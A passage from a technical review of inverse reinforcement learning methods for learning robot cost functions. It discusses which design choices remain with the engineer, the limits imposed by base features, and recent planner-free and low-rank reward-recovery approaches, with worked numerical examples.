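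These results are more than ten years old and, apart from the taxi test, come from small simulated worlds with rewards that the experimenters wrote. The benchmarks are still in use. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a 32-by-32 objectworld, with linear maximum entropy IRL and Wulfmeier and colleagues' network as baselines. They did not rerun FIRL, GPIRL or Choi and Kim's method, so their results do not show whether anyone has improved on the 2011 results.

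Their reward is minus half the squared distance between a state's features and one learned point. With ordinary distance, that reward is a sum with one term per feature, so moving away from colour 1 always has the same effect. In objectworld the effect reverses, since leaving colour 1 is bad when colour 2 is near and good when it is not. Distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space that expands rapidly away from any point, is not such a sum. Put the learned point at (1, 0) and consider four cells by their distances to the two colours:

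| Distance to colour 1 | Distance to colour 2 | True reward | Hyperbolic distance from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | 3.22 |

The good cell gets the highest reward and the bad cell the lowest, which ordinary distance cannot achieve for these four cells. The two neutral cells should tie but do not. In experiments with 50 objects and 16 repeats, the hyperbolic rewards beat both baselines on the training maps and on new ones. Rusu and colleagues also fitted 26 recorded walks through a museum gallery. Their best hyperbolic reward, with 15 parameters, predicted held-out walks better than a network with 1,601, but only four walks were held out, so this is weak evidence.

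Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, put a prior on the number of different experts in a mixed set of demonstrations, but each expert's reward is linear in the features. On a 10-by-10 objectworld, they separated two kinds of expert perfectly and three kinds only partly. Their most useful finding is that only one of 20 randomly generated grids contained red, blue and black objects, the colours that the three kinds of expert cared about. A method can therefore fail on a small random grid because the experts had no chance to behave differently there.

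*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) combines convergence theory for neural-network rewards with tests on continuous-action tasks, where it is impossible to list all the states, as FIRL and GPIRL require. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses no planner and trains a model to map behaviour directly to rewards. On a small gridworld benchmark from 2019, this approach matched or beat a method that first learns how the demonstrator plans, in every condition tested. Unlike FIRL and its successors, it needs examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, about 5,000 pairs in that test.

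## Which choices were still the designer's

An engineer who writes a cost function by hand chooses the features, decides how they combine and sets every weight. Linear MMP learned the weights. The boosting and conjunction-building methods also learned the combinations, so the designer no longer had to think of ones such as "slope and grass" in advance. The designer still had to supply the base features and choose the new learners' settings.

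In the table, "kept" means the designer still makes the choice. "Moved" means the method makes it, but under a setting the designer picks. "Removed" means nobody has to make it.

| Choice | Linear MMP | MMPBoost | LEARCH | FIRL | Choi and Kim | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base features | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| How they combine | Kept | Moved to tree size | Moved to type of learner | Moved to tree size | Moved to priors | Moved to kernel |
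| Planner and dynamics | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Loss field | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed | Moved to model of mistakes | Moved to model of mistakes |
| Type and size of learner | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Moved to priors | Moved to kernel and inducing points |
| Stopping rule | Moved to weight penalty | Kept | Kept | Mostly removed | Moved to priors | Moved to priors |
| Demonstrations | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, and they must be flawless | Kept | Kept |

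### Settings that came with the automation

The designer doesn't choose which features MMPBoost combines, but the size of its trees limits how many can interact, and Levine et al. tried several settings before choosing one. For LEARCH, Ratliff and colleagues suggest training several kinds of learner and comparing them on held-out paths. This replaces the engineer's judgement with a measurement but requires more demonstrations.

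Choi and Kim's priors let the designer encode knowledge about the task. For the taxi drivers, they required every weight to be negative and gave the destination a reward of zero, so that a simulated driver could not gain reward by circling a block.

In the Gaussian-process method, the designer chooses the inducing points, the feature lists whose rewards the method learns directly. Levine and colleagues say that any set works if it covers the reward function well, and that the feature lists of the states in the demonstrations are often a good choice. That default leaves out whatever the expert avoided. If the expert never drove on sloping grass, no inducing point combines slope and grass, and the method has to use the kernel to estimate the reward there from other kinds of ground.

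The three methods based on MMP also need a loss field, so the designer has to decide how wrong a near miss is. On Crusher's overhead maps, a scale parameter set how fast the loss grew with distance from the drawn path. Ratliff and colleagues also scored held-out paths with a distance-based loss, so the designer's view of what counted as close enough affected both training and scoring. FIRL has no loss field, only a margin whose size rescales the reward. The two probabilistic methods use a formula for how often the expert makes mistakes of each size.

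All six methods need a planner that can run many times during training, and the cost they learn is fitted to that planner. Crusher, for example, drove too boldly when its onboard planner used costs that Silver and colleagues had trained on the long-range planner. Ratliff and colleagues point out that planners become approximate, and often randomized, as the number of dimensions grows, so LEARCH was harder to apply to problems such as moving a jointed arm than to driving across a map.

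### Where the base features came from

In the off-road driving experiment, Ratliff and colleagues started from the robot's engineered feature maps and let MMPBoost add to them. Even the simplest measurements took some design. To compute a cell's slope, the software first had to estimate a ground plane from the laser returns, and somebody chose the height ranges above that plane in which it counted returns. So when MMPBoost beat weeks of hand tuning, it was combining measurements that people had already designed.

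The footstep learner relied on people even more. According to Ratliff and colleagues, its inputs included the distance from each candidate foothold to the other feet, the square of that distance, and a measure of stability. To compute stability, the software found the largest circle that fits inside the triangle the supporting feet would form after the step, and took the exponential of minus its radius. The radius roughly measures how far the robot's weight can shift before it tips. The neural networks could not have worked out the radius from the other inputs, so an engineer had to know that stability mattered. The radius depends on all three sides of the triangle, but the distances run only from the new foothold to the other feet, not between those feet.

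In Silver and colleagues' timed test on Crusher's maps, about 70 per cent of LEARCH's improvement over the engineered map came from using the full set of features, and the other 30 per cent came from setting better costs for the engineer's five terrain classes.

MMPBoost's satellite experiment is the best evidence that boosting can replace feature engineering. It succeeded with little more than blurred copies of a grey image, and Ratliff and colleagues concluded that boosting could in principle do without feature engineering on any overhead imagery. The log-linear version of LEARCH later did well with similar inputs, so blurred brightness evidently carried enough information to imitate people on that kind of terrain.

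The designer still chose to give each cell a blurred summary of its surroundings and decided how far that summary should reach. A Gaussian blur weights the surrounding cells only by distance, so it loses information about direction. Suppose a bright road runs through one cell, and another cell lies among scattered bright stones, with the same average brightness at every distance. The two cells have identical inputs, so no tree can tell them apart. To handle any image, MMPBoost would need inputs that keep more of the picture, such as the brightness of every neighbouring cell. Wulfmeier and colleagues' neural network later learned its own filters over neighbouring cells, but the designer still had to choose the filters' size.

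### Two places with the same features

The road and the stones are an instance of a limit that applies to all six methods. Let $x(s,a)$ be the list of base features of a state and action. Each method returns a reward of the form

$$r(s,a)=g\big(x(s,a)\big)$$

for some function $g$. A function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so two states with identical base features get the same reward for the same action, whatever the demonstrations. To complete the proof, we have to check that each method's reward has this form:

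- In linear MMP, $g(x)=-w^\top x$.
- MMPBoost adds trees to the weighted sum. A tree trained on the base features is a function of $x$, and so is a tree that also uses the outputs of earlier trees.
- LEARCH's reward is $-e^{s(x)}$, where $s$ is a sum of functions of $x$.
- FIRL gives each state the average reward of its leaf, and the tests on the way to the leaf use only component features.
- Choi and Kim's reward is a weighted sum of conjunctions of the base features. Averaging it over many samples gives another function of $x$.
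- The Gaussian-process reward is $K_{r,u}K_{u,u}^{-1}u$. A state's row in $K_{r,u}$ holds the kernel values between its feature list and the inducing points, so two states with the same list have the same row.

FIRL's quadratic program can give different rewards to two states with the same features, but the tree then averages them, so both states get the same final reward.

Suppose a robot's map records slope and grass but not wetness. An expert crosses three cells of dry, flat grass rather than four cells of flat bare ground. Elsewhere, the expert crosses five cells of flat bare ground rather than two cells of flat grass, because that grass is waterlogged. If each cell of flat bare ground has penalty $b$ and each cell of flat grass has penalty $g$, the first choice requires $3g\le4b$ and the second requires $5b\le2g$. So $g$ would have to be at most 1.33 times $b$ and at least 2.5 times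 $b$, which is impossible if both are positive. The expert's choices are sensible, but no function of slope and grass alone explains both.

The methods fail in different ways here. In MMP's objective, with a loss of 1 per cell off the demonstrated route, the two margin violations add up to

$$(3g-4b+4)+(5b-2g+2)=b+g+6 .$$

The sum decreases as both costs decrease, so MMP and MMPBoost reduce both costs to the lowest permitted value. All flat ground then has the same cost, so the planner always takes the shorter route and the robot drives into the waterlogged grass.

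FIRL gets both choices wrong in its first round. With a margin of 1, no discounting, and a robot that may stand still, its program gives −1 to every cell of dry grass and bare ground and −3 to the two waterlogged cells. The tree cannot separate the two kinds of grass, so if these are the only cells on the map, all five cells of flat grass get the average, −1.8. The dry route then totals −5.4 against −4 for the bare ground, and the waterlogged route totals −3.6 against −5. In later rounds, the program's objective can never reach zero, because no single reward for flat grass fits both choices. A designer could treat a nonzero objective as a warning that a feature is missing, although an expert's mistake can also cause one.

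For the taxi data, Choi and Kim sorted speed limits into four bands, the highest covering everything above 40 miles an hour. A 45-mile-an-hour road and a 65-mile-an-hour road therefore had the same features if they matched in type and number of lanes. If the listed features are the complete set, segment length was not one of them, so a 50-metre segment had the same reward as an otherwise identical 500-metre one.

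A missing feature does less harm when a listed feature is correlated with it. If waterlogged grass is darker than dry grass and the map includes image brightness, a tree can learn to avoid dark grass. But the robot would also avoid dry grass that is dark for some other reason, and it would cross waterlogged grass that looks bright in strong sunlight.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies learners whose features differ from the expert's. It defines "teaching risk" as a measure of how much worse than optimal a policy can be when it looks optimal to the learner. Suppose the expert's reward is linear, with a weight of −6 on wetness, and two routes have the same number of cells, the same total slope and the same amount of grass. A learner without the wetness feature is indifferent between them, but if one route has two more waterlogged cells,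 its reward is 12 lower under the expert's weights. More demonstrations do not remove the risk. It falls only if the learner gets the missing feature or one closely related to it.

### Richer rewards leave more to the tie-break

Adding base features loosens the limit but creates another problem. In choices B and C, the expert takes flat grass or bare slope rather than a slightly longer route over flat bare ground. Suppose that these are the only demonstrations and that the expert never went near sloping grass. A linear cost that fits both choices can assign sloping grass at most 5/3 the cost of flat bare ground. That bound is wrong but definite, whereas a cost function built from trees or conjunctions can assign sloping grass any positive cost and fit both choices equally well.

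The same thing happens whenever one class of rewards contains another. Any reward in the smaller class that fits the demonstrations is also in the larger class, and the larger class usually has more that fit. Each method still has to return one answer, so its built-in preferences decide between them. In this example:

- LEARCH with a tree that splits only where its data differ never gives sloping grass a leaf of its own. It goes into the same leaf as bare slope or flat grass, so its cost falls along with theirs.
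- FIRL's program changes rewards as little as possible. If the map has some sloping grass away from the routes, those cells keep a reward of zero while the other ground gets −1, and the tree makes "slope and grass" a leaf with the best reward on the map.
- In the Gaussian-process method, suppose that flat bare ground has a reward of −1.5 and flat grass and bare slope have −1 each. If slope and grass have equal relevance weights, the predicted reward for sloping grass is $-2\rho+1.5\rho^2$, where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. That is between −0.67 and 0 for every $\rho$, better than any of the other three.

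All three would send the robot onto sloping grass, the one kind of ground where its wheels slip, because of the choice of demonstrations. An expert who thinks it obvious to avoid sloping grass may never think to demonstrate avoiding it. The learner gets evidence only from a demonstration like choice A, where the expert takes a long detour around the grass.

Even unlimited demonstrations fix a reward only up to a number attached to each state. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), start from an exact form of this for an expert who follows the maximum entropy model over a fixed number of steps. Let $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and pick any state values $\nu_t(s)$, with zero after the last step. Then exactly one reward produces the expert's behaviour with those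 values:

$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

With 100 states, five actions and 20 steps, there are 10,000 rewards to find and 2,000 of these numbers to choose freely.

Coarse base features limit which rewards the learner can represent. If the reward depends only on four terrain types and does not change with time, it can take at most four values. If the designer instead uses each cell's coordinates as base features, every cell can have its own reward. The learner could then explain almost any behaviour, but the reward would be useless on another map. The designer therefore has to decide which differences between places can affect the reward, because the demonstrations alone do not determine this.

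### Asking an expert for features

The workshop paper *Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Instructed Feature Construction* (Singliar and Margineantu, 2012) proposed getting the missing features from a domain expert. The expert can list the features, and the algorithm can learn the rest from demonstrations. This is reasonable because people such as Abbeel and Ng's highway driver can list what they care about more easily than they can weigh it.

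How long the list should be depends on the method that will use it. FIRL handled distractor features well, so an expert can list anything that might matter, but MMPBoost did not, and a careless list is likely to hurt its results. With either method, omitting a relevant feature can do severe damage, yet Choi and Kim call it only "a small assumption" that an expert supplies every relevant one.

That is a large assumption in practice. Experts forget to mention what they do without thinking, which is often why they prefer to demonstrate a task instead of describing it. They may also name properties that the robot cannot measure, such as whether the ground feels soft. A designer might get better answers by using the demonstrations than by asking "what matters to you?" If the learner finds two places with the same features, and the expert drove through one but around the other, the designer can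 show the expert both and ask how they differ. For the waterlogged meadow, the expert would probably give the right answer at once.

### Choosing features automatically

Another approach is to generate many candidate features by formula and let an algorithm choose among them. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, by Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, does this for continuous states, such as the position and speed of a moving object. The candidates are polynomials in the state variables. Matching the averages of $x$ and $x^2$ in the expert's behaviour also matches the variance of $x$, so polynomial features let a learner reproduce the statistical moments of the states the expert visits. The algorithm selects a small set of these features, which keeps the reward readable.

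Polynomials can express some of what FIRL builds. For yes-or-no features, the product of slope and grass is 1 only where both are present, so it equals the conjunction "slope and grass". The 31 binary features in Choi and Kim's highway test have 465 such pairwise products, far fewer than the 618 trillion possible conjunctions. But a rule that combines four conditions needs a polynomial of degree four, and the number of products grows quickly with the degree. On continuous variables, polynomials also poorly represent sharp thresholds, such as a rule that applies only within two car-lengths of a police car. And since every candidate is a function of the state variables, two states with the same values for those variables still get the same reward.

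Shehab and colleagues go further and require no candidates. They write a reward that changes over time as a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each time step. If a few features with changing weights produce all the columns, the rank of the matrix is the number of features. For example, a delivery robot might be rewarded for reaching a depot in the morning, its charging station in the evening and some mixture of the two at midday. Its reward matrix has rank 2, however many time steps there are. So they search for the lowest-rank matrix among all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour.

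Minimising the rank directly is very hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem and tends to give a low rank. Repeatedly reweighting the singular values gave identical results in their experiments. They also look for the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval as long as a constant reward fits the behaviour inside it, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes in polynomial time. In several gridworlds, they report rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods.

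Of the approaches here, Shehab and colleagues' method comes closest to removing the choice of base features, but it finds a different kind of feature. FIRL's "slope and grass" is a rule that applies to any map with slope and grass. A feature in Shehab and colleagues' method is a column of numbers, one for each state and action in the training environment, so it has no value for a cell on a new map. The rank is also uninformative for a reward that stays the same over time, as the rewards learned by FIRL, MMPBoost and LEARCH all do. Every column is then identical, so the rank is 1 and the single feature is the reward itself.

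The method also depends on accurate action probabilities, which take a great deal of data to estimate. Shehab and colleagues bound the error in the logarithm of each estimated probability. For an action that the expert chooses at least 20 per cent of the time, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 2.1 after 100 recorded visits to a state at a given time step, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of eight. After 1,000 visits, the bound is 0.27. The true errors will often be smaller, but few people could record 1,000 visits to every state at every step.

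### Learning without a planner

The planner appears as "kept" for every method in the table, and running it is often the slowest part of training. van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, removed it for experts who follow the maximum entropy model. They begin with a reward that fits the behaviour trivially, $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Under this reward, the value of every state is

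$$\log\sum_a e^{\log\pi(a\mid s)}=\log 1=0 ,$$

so all future states are equally good, looking ahead makes no difference, and the agent picks each action with exactly the expert's probability. Every other reward that fits differs from this one only by a number attached to each state, as in Shehab and colleagues' formula. To single out one reward, the designer chooses a reference policy $\mu$ and requires the average reward under $\mu$ to be zero in every state. The algorithm needs only a record of states, actions and next states:

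1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and let $\hat u(s,a)$ be the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Start with $v=0$ everywhere.
3. For each recorded move from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, compute $\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\big(\gamma v(s',a')-\hat u(s',a')\big)$. Train a regression to predict this number from $s$ and $a$, and let its predictions be the new $v$.
4. Repeat step 3 until $v$ settles down.
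5. Return $r(s,a)=\hat u(s,a)-\gamma v(s,a)+\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\big(\gamma v(s,a')-\hat u(s,a')\big)$.

Any standard classifier and regressor will do, including boosted trees. van der Laan and colleagues report results as good as maximum entropy IRL or better, and they prove bounds on the error. However, the method can need more regressions than the title suggests. Each one multiplies the remaining error by $\gamma$. With 10,000 recorded moves, matching a statistical error of one over the square root of the sample size takes about 44 regressions for $\gamma=0.9$ and about 460 for $\gamma=0.99$. Errors in the classifier can also grow by a factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$.

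The designer's influence now enters through the reference policy. If $r_0$ is the expert's true reward, the formula works out to

$$r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^\mu(s')\big]-V^\mu(s),$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the total discounted true reward from starting in $s$ and following $\mu$. This equals $r_0$ only if $r_0$ already averages zero under $\mu$ in every state. A reward that depends only on the state, like FIRL's, cannot satisfy that condition unless it is zero everywhere.

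Suppose a fork on flat bare ground offers two actions. One leads through a cell of sloping grass and the other through a cell of flat bare ground, and both routes end at a goal with zero reward. The true rewards are −6 for sloping grass and −1 for bare ground, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\mu$ chooses between the two actions at random. The recovered rewards are −2.25 for turning towards the sloping grass and +2.25 for turning away from it. Inside the sloping-grass cell, every action has a reward of 0, since both actions there lead to the goal. On this map, a robot with these rewards behaves like the expert. If a designer looked the rewards up by terrain on a new map with a long stretch of sloping grass, the robot would be penalised once for turning onto it and get a reward of 0 for each cell after that.

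Van der Laan and colleagues state that the exact reward matters when the environment changes. They prove that when two policies are compared in the same environment, any reward that fits, even the trivial one, gives the same difference between their values. This result applies to a company comparing two ways of responding to its customers, but not to a robot that learns on one map and drives on another, which is the use for which Ratliff and colleagues designed MMPBoost and LEARCH.

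The classifier also uses the base features, so two states with the same feature list again get the same reward for the same action. The method suits experts whose behaviour varies. If an expert always turns the same way at a fork, the true probability of the other turn may be tiny, and the data contain no examples of it. A classifier that estimates this probability as 1 in 100 gives the turn a trivial reward of −4.6, while one that estimates it as 1 in 10,000 gives −9.2, so the size of the penalty depends on how the classifier handles actions absent from the data.
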